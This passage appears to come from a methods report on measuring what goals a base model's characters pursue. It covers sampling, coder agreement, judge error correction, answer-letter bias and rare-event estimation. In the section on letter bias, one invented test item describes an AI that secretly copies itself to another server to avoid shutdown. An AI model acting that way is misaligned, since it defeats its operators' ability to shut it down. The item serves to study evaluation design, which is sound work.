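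There is a reasonable case for deleting rare tokens, though. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, attributes the poor quality of plain sampling to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together come up too often. For example, if 0.5% of the probability at every step goes to tokens that make no sense, a 200-token story has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

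Cutting off the unreliable tail makes stories more readable, but the tail is part of the prior being measured, and cutting it also removes unusual plot turns that make perfect sense. I would therefore sample from the full distribution, count the nonsensical completions, and repeat part of the study with top-p at 0.95. If each goal's share hardly changes, the nonsense isn't driving the result.

The sampling settings need to be stated explicitly because programs have their own defaults. Plain sampling means a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and a top-k equal to the vocabulary size.

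### Labelling the goals

Before labelling starts, the researcher writes a coding manual that defines each goal, gives examples and explains how to label cases that coders are likely to disagree about. For example, if a character wants both to get rich and to avoid laying off staff, the rule might be to record the goal she chooses when she can't have both, and to use "unclear" if she never has to choose.

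Two people then label the same sample of completions separately, without knowing which model wrote them or what result the researcher hopes for. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of completions to which they give the same label. But two coders who guessed would also agree some of the time, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

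Suppose both coders use the three labels 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and agree on 84% of completions. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.46)/0.54, or about 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for more than two coders or for samples with missing labels.

Kappa matters most for rare goals. If two coders each find revenge in 8 of 200 completions, but have only 3 of those in common, they agree on 190 completions (95%), yet kappa is only 0.35. The percentage is high because most of the stories obviously have nothing to do with revenge. Agreement is therefore worth reporting separately for each goal. If it is poor, the coders can discuss their differences and improve the manual, but they should then measure agreement again on completions they haven't discussed.

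Some completions have no goal to label. The model may drift into an advertisement or a list of links, produce gibberish, or write a coherent page in which Ines walks to the harbour and looks at the sea. Coders should count each kind separately because the causes differ. Some stories also stop before a goal emerges, so the researcher should use a trial run to choose a long enough completion length.

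Dropping the unclear cases can change the result considerably. If 48 of 100 completions show care for others and 20 are unclear, the share showing care is 48% of all completions but 60% of those with a clear goal. If every unclear character also cared for others, the share would be 68% of all completions. A careful report gives the first two figures and mentions the third as an upper limit.

The averaging method also starts to matter once completions drop out, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out for answers that models fail to give. Suppose one opening yields 50 clear completions, 40 of which show care, and another yields only 10, of which 2 show care. The average of the two shares, 80% and 20%, is 50%. Pooling the completions gives 42 out of 60, or 70%, because the first opening now counts five times as much as the second. The average of the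 shares is usually the right figure because it keeps the prompt weights the researcher chose in advance.

### How precise is the count?

Now for a complete invented dataset. A researcher writes 40 openings and samples 50 completions of each. To keep the arithmetic simple, all 2,000 completions show one of three goals:

| Goal | Completions | Share | 95% interval if independent | 95% interval allowing for shared openings |
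| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care for others | 1,200 | 60% | 58–62% | 53–67% |
| Self-advancement | 600 | 30% | 28–32% | 23–37% |
| Power over others | 200 | 10% | 9–11% | 6–14% |

The narrower intervals treat the completions as 2,000 independent draws. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another, is then √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000) for care, or 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

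But the completions are not independent. Fifty stories about Ines resemble one another more than they resemble fifty stories about a retired boxer, so the fiftieth tells us less than the first. The intra-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between openings. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study patients grouped by clinic, and they correct for it with the design effect, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives as

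design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

where K is the number of observations in each group. With K = 50 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 2,000 completions are therefore worth about 2,000/10.8 = 185 independent ones. The standard error on care rises to 3.6 points, and the interval becomes 53 to 67%. (The table uses the same correlation for all three goals, though in practice each has its own.)

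A correlation of 0.2 means that the share of care varies between openings with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Real correlations could well be higher. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 assistant models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the request and 100 answers to each. Setting aside the average differences between models, their figures imply that the version of the request accounts for about 82% of the variation in originality and 31% of the variation in the number of ideas. Neither percentage carries over to goals, because these are creativity scores from assistants and some versions were meant to change the answers. But if the correlation for goals were 0.82, our 2,000 completions would give only as much information as 49 independent ones.

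The narrow interval is about right only for describing how the model continues these 40 openings. In that case, differences between the openings add no uncertainty, and the standard error is about 1 point. Any claim about the model's characters in general needs the wider interval, and the openings need to be a fair sample of the kind of text in question. *New Report*, from NIST, the American standards institute, makes the same distinction between a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

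In a real study, the researcher doesn't have to guess ρ. They can use clustered standard errors, as Miller recommends. He found that these were up to three times as large as naive standard errors on widely used tests of language models. Or they can use a bootstrap, in which a program draws 40 openings at random with replacement, keeps each opening's 50 completions together, recalculates the shares, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

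### More openings or more completions?

The uncertainty in a share has two parts. With n openings and K completions of each, where pᵢ is the true share for opening i,

variance = Var(pᵢ)/n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nK)

The first part comes from the choice of openings and the second from the luck of the draw within each opening. For care in the invented dataset, they are 0.048/40 = 0.0012 and 0.192/2,000 = 0.0001, so the openings account for over nine-tenths of the variance. More completions reduce only the second part. The alternatives look like this, again with ρ = 0.2:

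| Openings | Completions of each | Total | Effective sample | Margin on 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 185 | ±7.1 points |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 198 | ±6.8 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 714 | ±3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,667 | ±2.4 points |

Sampling ten times as many completions from the same openings barely reduces the margin of error. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 40/0.2 = 200 independent draws. Spreading the original 2,000 completions over 200 openings halves the margin without extra computation.

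The extra openings have to be substantially different. Changing Ines to Clara and the ferry to a bus produces a near-copy, and its completions belong in the same group as the original's. Writing a thousand distinct openings is hard work, so it makes sense to draw them from existing text.

A few completions per opening are still useful. With only one, we can't estimate ρ or tell whether a 60% share of kind completions means that most openings are mixed or that 60% of them always produce kindness. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) adds that repeated answers help find wrongly labelled test questions. About ten completions of each of 200 openings seems a sensible compromise.

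### When a model does the labelling

Labelling 2,000 stories by hand takes weeks, so researchers often give the job to a language model, called a judge. They estimate two measures of its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of the stories. Sensitivity is the share of stories with a given goal in which the judge finds that goal, and specificity is the share of stories without the goal that the judge correctly marks as lacking it.

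Suppose our researcher also wants to know about revenge. It isn't one of the three categories, so the judge answers a separate yes-or-no question about each of the 2,000 completions and finds revenge in 4%, or 80 of them. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.97. These numbers are invented but realistic: *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured 0.871 and 0.968 for GPT-5.4 on the task of deciding whether two reviewers' points were similar. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the correction, which dates from 1978:

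true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.04 + 0.97 − 1)/0.87, or about 1.1%. Only about 23 of the 2,000 stories involve revenge, and the judge correctly flags 21 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 1,977, or 59 stories, so nearly three-quarters of the stories in the raw count don't involve revenge.

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overcounts rare labels and undercounts common ones. With these error rates, the switch from overcounting to undercounting comes at a true share of 23%. The judge would measure a goal with a true share of 10% at nearly 12%, and one with a true share of 60% at 55%. Uncorrected counts therefore make a model's characters look more varied than they are.

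However, the corrected figure is sensitive to small changes in the specificity. If the specificity were 0.98, the figure would be 2.3%, and at 0.96 it would be zero. If people had labelled 200 stories without revenge and 50 with it, the formula from Lee and colleagues would give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate, even before accounting for the shared openings. For a rare goal, it is more efficient to have people read all 80 stories that the judge flagged, to remove the false alarms, and then a random sample of the rest, to look for misses.

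The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same everywhere. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with biology questions. It scored judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. When both models' results were corrected with error rates measured on one of them, the wrong model could come out ahead with high statistical confidence. Anyone comparing the goals of two base models should therefore check the judge against human labels for each model, and preferably for each genre too, since a judge might mistake a thriller's menacing tone for a desire for power.

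Relying on a single judge is another risk. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate the safety of 141 replies. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Asking the same judge again added almost no information, so the money is better spent on a second and third judge. Several judges can still make the same mistake, so human labels remain necessary.

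Features unrelated to goals may also affect a judge's labels. In the plastic-bottle study by Haase and colleagues, the automatic scorer tended to give longer ideas higher originality scores, with a correlation of 0.35. Researchers should therefore check whether longer completions get different labels. The order of the options may matter too. Messing cites earlier work in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice test moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. A judge that picks a goal from a list is also answering a multiple-choice question, so researchers should shuffle the list.

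### Goals that never appear

Suppose that none of the 2,000 invented completions shows a character who wants to maximise the number of trees. The true share could still be above zero. Its 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size, a standard rule that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for side effects that never occur in a drug trial. Treating the completions as independent gives 3/2,000, or 0.15%. With the effective sample of 185, the limit is about 1.6%. That second limit is still rough, because nobody can measure the intra-prompt correlation of a goal that never appeared.

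The limit also assumes that whoever labelled the stories would have noticed the goal whenever it appeared. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in an AI agent's conversations, and concludes that a count of zero from a judge cannot limit the true rate without independent human labels. If the judge's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is known, we can divide the limit by it. A sensitivity of 0.90 raises the limit from 1.6% to 1.8%, and a sensitivity of 0.2 raises it to about 8%. Getting the limit below one in ten thousand would take at least 30,000 independent stories and a judge that missed nothing, so for goals that rare it is more practical to work directly from the model's probabilities.

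## Scoring answers by their probability

In scoring, a researcher gives the model an opening and a candidate continuation and reads off the continuation's probability, instead of sampling completions. Scoring needs no labelling and involves no random draws, so repeating it gives the same result.

Scoring removes only the random error from sampling answers within each opening, which was the smaller source of error in the invented dataset of 40 openings. Exact probabilities would reduce the standard error on care for others from 3.6 points to about 3.5, so a researcher who scores answers still needs many different openings.

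### From tokens to phrases

Suppose the opening is "More than anything, Ines wanted to", and the researcher scores three continuations. To score a phrase, they add the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. In this invented example each word is one token:

| Continuation | First word | Second word | Sum | Probability | Share of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
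| help people | −2.12 | −1.90 | −4.02 | 1.8% | 60% |
| get rich | −2.41 | −2.30 | −4.71 | 0.9% | 30% |
| take control | −3.51 | −2.30 | −5.81 | 0.3% | 10% |

The last column normalises the options against each other, which means dividing each probability by the total for all of them:

share of option i = P(yᵢ | x) / Σⱼ P(yⱼ | x)

Here x is the opening and the y's are the options. The three options together have only 3% of the probability, and the other 97% goes to continuations such as "go home". If the researcher added "go home" as a fourth option and the model gave it 6%, the share for "help people" would fall from 60% to 20%. The shares therefore depend on the list of options as well as the model. The 1.8% for "help people" also covers every continuation that starts with those words, including one in which Ines helps people only to steal their savings.

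Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Suppose the third option were "take control of the ferry company", and the four extra words had probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. This phrase expresses much the same goal as "take control", but its probability would be 0.018%, a hundredth of the probability of "help people".

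Researchers often correct for length by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. The long phrase then scores higher than "Help people" (−1.44 per token against −2.01), mainly because "of the" is easy to predict after "take control". Averages like these can help a model pick the right answer in a quiz, but they aren't the log-probabilities of any goal, so a researcher can't convert them into shares of probability. Writing options of similar length and detail works better.

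### Many ways to say the same thing

Ines might also want to "help others", "be useful" or "do some good". Each of these takes some of the probability that would otherwise go to "help people", so the score for one phrase understates the goal's probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They use a quiz question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and a wrong option such as "puddle" can get a higher probability than the correct one. Even trivial differences in wording can change the score. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as a reason for a bar closing, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first roughly 55 times as likely.

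This wouldn't affect the shares if every goal lost the same proportion, but some goals have more common paraphrases than others. Suppose the researcher scores a few more phrases for Ines:

| Goal | Phrases scored | Total probability | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care for others | help people 1.8%, help others 1.2%, be useful 0.6%, do some good 0.6% | 4.2% | 60% |
| Self-advancement | get rich 0.9%, make money 1.5% | 2.4% | 34% |
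| Power over others | take control 0.3%, give orders 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% |

The share for power falls from 10% to 6% because the first list happened to include the most common wording for power. The totals are still lower bounds, since nobody can list every paraphrase.

Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing an option's probability after the full question by its probability after a short neutral phrase. In the bar example, they divide by the probability of the same words after "because" alone. This removes the penalty for rare wording, which lowers both probabilities. Across 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, the correction gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 63% to 87% of them, depending on model size.

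For a prior over goals, though, the correction removes what we want to measure, which is how common each goal is. Suppose "help people" has a probability of 2.0% after the bare words "wanted to", and "take control" has 0.1%. Dividing the figures for Ines by these gives 0.9 for helping and 3 for control. Control now ranks first, even though the model is six times as likely to write that Ines wanted to help people as that she wanted to take control. The ratio is useful for checking whether an opening suggests its own answer, because it shows which goals the opening makes more likely than usual.

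*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) puts an upper limit on the effect of this competition by adding up the probability on all the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for every other string, which is too little to change the winner even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "puddle". For Ines, 97% of the probability lies outside the original three phrases, so the test can't rule out a different winner.

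Printing the options in the prompt can raise the total, but it doesn't always improve the answers. When Wiegreffe and colleagues printed the options with letters and included one solved example, all six of their models put nearly 100% of the probability on the listed letters. Yet two of the three base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, tended to become less accurate as the total rose. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise printing the options for models trained to follow instructions, but leaving them out for base models and correcting the scores instead. Their questions have right answers, unlike questions about goals, but a base model that struggles with lettered options on a quiz is likely to struggle with them on a questionnaire too.

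### Preferring the letter to the act

Printing the options also introduces a new error. Suppose a prompt describes an AI that learns its operators are about to shut it down. It can let them, which the researcher codes as aligned, or secretly copy itself to another server. The researcher asks the question twice, swapping the acts between the letters A and B. The probabilities are invented:

| Option A is | Probability of A | Probability of the aligned act |
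| --- | --- | --- |
| the aligned act | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| the misaligned act | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.525 |

A researcher who asked only the first version would report that the character behaves well 70% of the time, and one who asked only the second would report 35%. The average is 52.5%, so the model's answers favor the letter A and depend very little on which act is aligned. Labeling an act A roughly doubles its odds, while being the aligned act raises them by about 12%.

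Averaging works less well when the bias is extreme. If the model gives A a probability of 0.99 in both orders, each act averages 0.5. This looks like indifference, but the model may have a preference too weak to overcome the bias. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each order as well as the average. In this example A is also always the first option, so distinguishing a bias toward the letter from a bias toward the first option would require further versions in which the option labelled A comes second.

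Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured these biases on a large scale. They asked 43 models, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Each prompt contained a question, its lettered answers and the word "Answer:". The researchers took the probability of each letter as the next token, rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million Americans.

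All the models favoured the letter A, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias remained when A was no longer the first option. With GPT-2, reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could turn a population with too few women into one with too many.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged over the orders in which the answers could appear, using up to 5,000 per question. On every question, the base models' averaged probabilities were almost the same for each answer. Most Americans answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but the base models gave "yes" and "no" about equal probability. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question without generally getting closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the closest of them, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

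These results undermined some earlier conclusions about whose views models represent. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, held moderate views, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers were closest to an even split, so a model answering at random would resemble them too.

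A study of goals could make the same mistake by treating an even split between power and benevolence as evidence that the characters are varied. The study could check for this by including questions, like the birth question, whose answers are already known for the population in the prompt. If the model splits evenly on those as well, its even split on goals is not evidence of varied characters.

### Are a base model's answers stable?

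The models in that study are old, but more recent work has found the same problem. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested three base models on questions about values with numbered options. In every set of questions, each model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The paper leaves the base models out of its analysis of values because they had never learned the answer format.

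*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result for a question about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. On one set of short chats, the base version of OLMo 2 answered "AI" 89% of the time with the options in one order and 0% in the other. Instability also appears outside questionnaires. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests facts such as the locations of cities and finds instruction-tuned models more stable than their base versions in 77.8% of comparisons.

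The bias can also favour the last option. *QSTN* (2025) describes earlier tests by the same team in which all nine models did so. Llama-3.1-8B chose an answer over 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Researchers therefore can't measure the bias on one model and subtract it from another's answers.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability, which are getting the same result when the same prompt is run again and getting the same result when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Scoring passes the first test automatically, so only the second is informative. A model could pass both tests and still provide no evidence about its characters, for example if it always preferred the word "benevolence", whatever the question.

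Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, applied the second test to five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

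Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When they made the model choose between two countries, it ranked them, but when they added "no preference" as an option, it chose that every time. They conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the question format. However, developers train assistants to avoid such comparisons, so the model may have chosen the neutral answer out of habit despite valuing the lives differently. Either way, a researcher who offers only two goals will get a ranking of them even if the characters care about neither.

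Khan and colleagues studied finished models, mostly assistants, and read their written answers instead of token probabilities, so their figures don't transfer directly to base models. They don't reject questionnaires in principle, but they recommend that researchers publish their design before running the experiment, so that nobody can try several formats and report the most striking one. The evidence is worse for a base model than for an assistant, because in some formats the order of the options determines nearly every answer.

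### Goals too rare to sample

Scoring has an advantage for goals too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Suppose a model gives "maximise the number of trees" a probability of one in ten million after some opening. A researcher can compute that probability in a fraction of a second, but would need to sample about 30 million completions to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once. The score is only a lower limit on the probability of the goal, though, because a story can show a character planting trees at everyone else's expense without using those words.

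To estimate how often such stories occur, researchers can use importance sampling. They draw stories from a modified model that produces the rare goal more often, then give each story a weight that corrects for the modification. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a version of this for harmful replies from assistants:

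1. They compute the model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless examples, and take the difference. Adding this difference to the activity while the model writes makes harmful replies more common, a technique known as steering.
2. They choose how strongly to steer, how far to blend the steered model's probabilities with the original's, and when to switch back to the original model partway through a reply. They look for the combination that gives the least noisy estimate.
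3. They sample replies from the modified model, and a judge marks the harmful ones.
4. They multiply each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one, add up the results, and divide by the total number of replies.

In symbols, with k sampled replies,

estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)

P is the original model, Q is the modified model, and h is 1 if the judge marks the reply as harmful and 0 otherwise.

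To apply this to goals, suppose a researcher steers a base model towards power-seeking characters and samples 500 stories, of which 100 show a character seizing control of a country. If the original model is on average 0.0005 times as likely as the steered one to write each of those 100, the estimated share of the original model's stories that show such a takeover is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the researcher would have only a 5% chance of seeing one.

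Angell and colleagues tested the method on five assistant models with 313 harmful requests. They compared estimates from 1,000 steered replies per request with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies, and the two agreed closely for most requests. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The formula doesn't require an assistant model, but to use it on a base model, a researcher would have to find a steering direction for each goal and repeat the comparison with ordinary sampling.

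The method doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly finds the goal in 3% of ordinary stories, the weighted estimate will tend towards 3% or more, even if the true share is one in 10,000. Comparing the estimate with an ordinary count won't reveal this error if the same judge labels the stories for both. People should therefore read the flagged stories with the largest weights, since a few false alarms among them could account for most of the estimate.

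A goal can be rare because it is very unlikely after every opening, in which case steering the completions of one opening helps. It can also be rare because only a few unusual openings make it likely, and then the researcher has to find those openings. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one opening may be far off for a close paraphrase.

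In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the second case with very small models. They estimated how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top prediction, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They got the true values from about 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

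Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found the ranking less clear. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero, while the best of the earlier extrapolation methods tended to overestimate. Their method was often more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the earlier extrapolation method could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Someone checking for a dangerous goal might reasonably prefer an overestimate. The models had at most four layers and the inputs were random strings of tokens, so the setup was very different from a story about Ines.

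The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) would be easier to adapt. It scores revealing keywords after each prompt in a sample, then uses the highest scores to predict how often prompts with even higher scores will turn up later. The predictions worked for behaviours that had not appeared during the evaluation. To study goals, a researcher could score words such as "conquer" after several thousand openings and estimate how many openings in a much larger collection would make them likely.

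### Choosing between stories and questionnaires

Sampled stories should be the default for measuring how common different goals are among a base model's characters. The model writes the kind of text it learned from, and researchers don't have to guess the wording of a goal in advance. A scored questionnaire is more useful for detecting a change between two conditions, such as two checkpoints or a prompt and its control, when the possible answers are few and short. If the model's bias towards an answer letter is the same in both conditions, comparing the log-odds largely cancels it.

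Even then, the researcher should use the questionnaire only if the model puts most of its probability on the listed options, gives similar answers when their order changes, and does reasonably well on questions with known answers. *Represented but misread* marks results where the answer words have less than 30% of the probability, which is a sensible cutoff. Using several prompt formats is safer than using one, and Tice and colleagues used eight in their study of how pretraining data affects assistants. If a goal is too rare to appear in the stories, the researcher can score phrases to get a lower limit on its probability and use importance sampling to estimate the rest.

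Stories and questionnaires will often disagree. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that the profiles models get from questionnaires don't match the probabilities the models assign to text they might generate. If the questionnaire failed the checks, the stories are the better evidence, and averaging the two would only add noise.

If it passed, the two methods may be measuring different things. A questionnaire records what a character claims to want, and Mayor Ellis would have ticked "save the hospital". The two methods may also be eliciting different characters, because the text after "Answer:" in a list of lettered options is more likely to come from the author of an exam key than from a character like Ines. A researcher can test this by having Ines fill in the questionnaire within the story, after she has decided what to do with the ferry company.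 If her answers now match her actions, a different character probably answered the original questionnaire. If they still don't match, the model may be writing a character who misrepresents her goals, or it may still be responding to the format, which the researcher can check by reordering the options.

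## What human and fictional characters have been found to value

Most figures on what a base model's human characters value come from surveys. Researchers give the model a question from an opinion poll or values questionnaire, usually without saying who is answering, and compare its answers with those of real people. These studies record what characters say they think, not what characters in freely written stories try to achieve, so they don't directly estimate the prior over goals. They also provide almost no evidence about fictional characters.

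### From opinion polls to interviews

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with 60 demographic groups in the United States, using 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls on topics from abortion to automation. It measured the probability that a model gave each listed answer. The study tested nine models on questions from 15 polls, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2023). The spread of the base models' answers was closer to the public's than that of feedback-trained models. The paper reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a feedback-trained model, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

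The finding about base models is now less convincing, because it could be explained by the near-even splits between listed options that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. On many questions, an even split is closer to public opinion than a 99% majority is.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided the problem by not showing the model any options. They wrote the start of an interview and let the base model write the participant's reply. In some versions, an earlier exchange gave the participant's politics, income or religion. Another model then sorted each reply into one of the four answers Pew had offered, and its choices agreed moderately well with an expert's (a kappa of 0.66). They tested three base models and the assistants built from them on 59 questions about the economy, and told the assistants to play a participant.

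They measured error in two ways. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the public's. Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale each answer would have to move, so "strongly agree" is a smaller error for "agree" than for "disagree". These are the averages over seven conditions, one with no description of the participant and six with a described group:

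| Model | Total variation, base | Total variation, assistant | Wasserstein, base | Wasserstein, assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.443 | 0.643 |
| Even split, for comparison | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.582 |

The base models had lower error than their assistants in every comparison. They had lower error than an even split across the answer options in only 11 of 21 comparisons on total variation, but in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance. So their characters' answers tend to fall near the right part of the scale, but about a quarter of the answers would have to change to get the proportions right.

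The results on differences between groups are more encouraging, because base models seem to give different kinds of people different opinions in roughly the right pattern. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was, such as Democrats and Protestants, among the model's characters and among real people. For the base models, the two sets of distances had rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.75, though the characters' differences were only about 70% as large as the real ones. The assistants made the differences about twice as large as the real ones. Every question was about economics, so it is unknown whether the pattern extends to what those people want from life. The poll also dates from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025.

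Two other studies also favour base models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that the assistant reproduced survey answers less accurately than its own base model in every model family where the two could be compared. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, relates each model's error to how much the human answers varied, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). From 0 to 1, the error, measured as total variation distance, falls by about 0.25 for a base model and rises by about 0.10 for an assistant.

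The *SimBench* result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that answered every yes-or-no question 50:50 would have an error of 0.5 when everyone agreed and 0 when people split evenly, so its error would fall even faster than a base model's as disagreement grew. To show that base models know something about varied populations, a study has to compare them with an even split, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did.

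### Ten values in 106 models

Zhang and colleagues measured Schwartz's ten values in 106 models. These values are closer to goals than opinions about the economy are. They asked each model 242 questions from the World Values Survey, converted the answers to numbers, and combined them into a score for each value. A model's neutral profile is its ten scores when it answers with no instructions about who it is.

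They then set up a regression for each value:

score = β₀ + β₁ log(number of parameters) + β₂ (stage) + β₃ (family) + error

Stage is 0 for a base model and 1 for a chat model, so β₂ is the average difference between chat and base models after allowing for size and family. If β₂ for power were −0.1, chat models would score 0.1 lower on power than comparable base models. These ten coefficients would be useful to someone studying base models, but the paper doesn't report any of them or say which values rise or fall with stage. Zhang and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers may be able to calculate them.

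The paper gives each model's distance from the average human for matched pairs of base and chat models. The distances are measured on a two-dimensional map of the ten scores, made with a method (UMAP) that keeps similar profiles together but can distort longer distances. The base model is closer to the human average in 13 of 24 pairs, which is about what chance would give. The paper describes instruction tuning as moving Qwen models almost directly towards the human reference, but in 9 of the 18 Qwen pairs the chat model is farther from it than the base model.

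The Qwen3 models show how unstable these distances are. The third column gives the base model's distance after the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt:

| Qwen3 model | Base | Base, told to think step by step | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 2.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| 1.7B | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 4B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 8B | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 14B | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The base models in one family presumably learned from much the same text. If the neutral profile reflected the people in that text, the 1.7B and 4B models should be about equally far from the human average, but one is five times as far away as the other. Across all 18 Qwen base models, the extra sentence changes the distance by 2.1 on average, almost as much as instruction tuning does (2.4). A measurement this sensitive to one stock phrase is poor evidence about a stable population of characters.

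Another problem is how the study combines answers. Each human point on the map is one person who answered the whole survey. A model receives each question separately, so a base model may answer each one as a different person, and its score averages them all. Zhang and colleagues repeated the survey with 625 descriptions of the respondent's circumstances, but this mostly shows how the average changes with those circumstances. Their finding that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than any national population therefore can't show whether the models' characters are alike.

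The labels are also debatable. Five language models labeled each survey question with the values it measures. All five linked the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which the paper presents as a case of high confidence. Benevolence, which in Schwartz's scheme means care for the people close to you, seems a more natural label.

### Values in conflict

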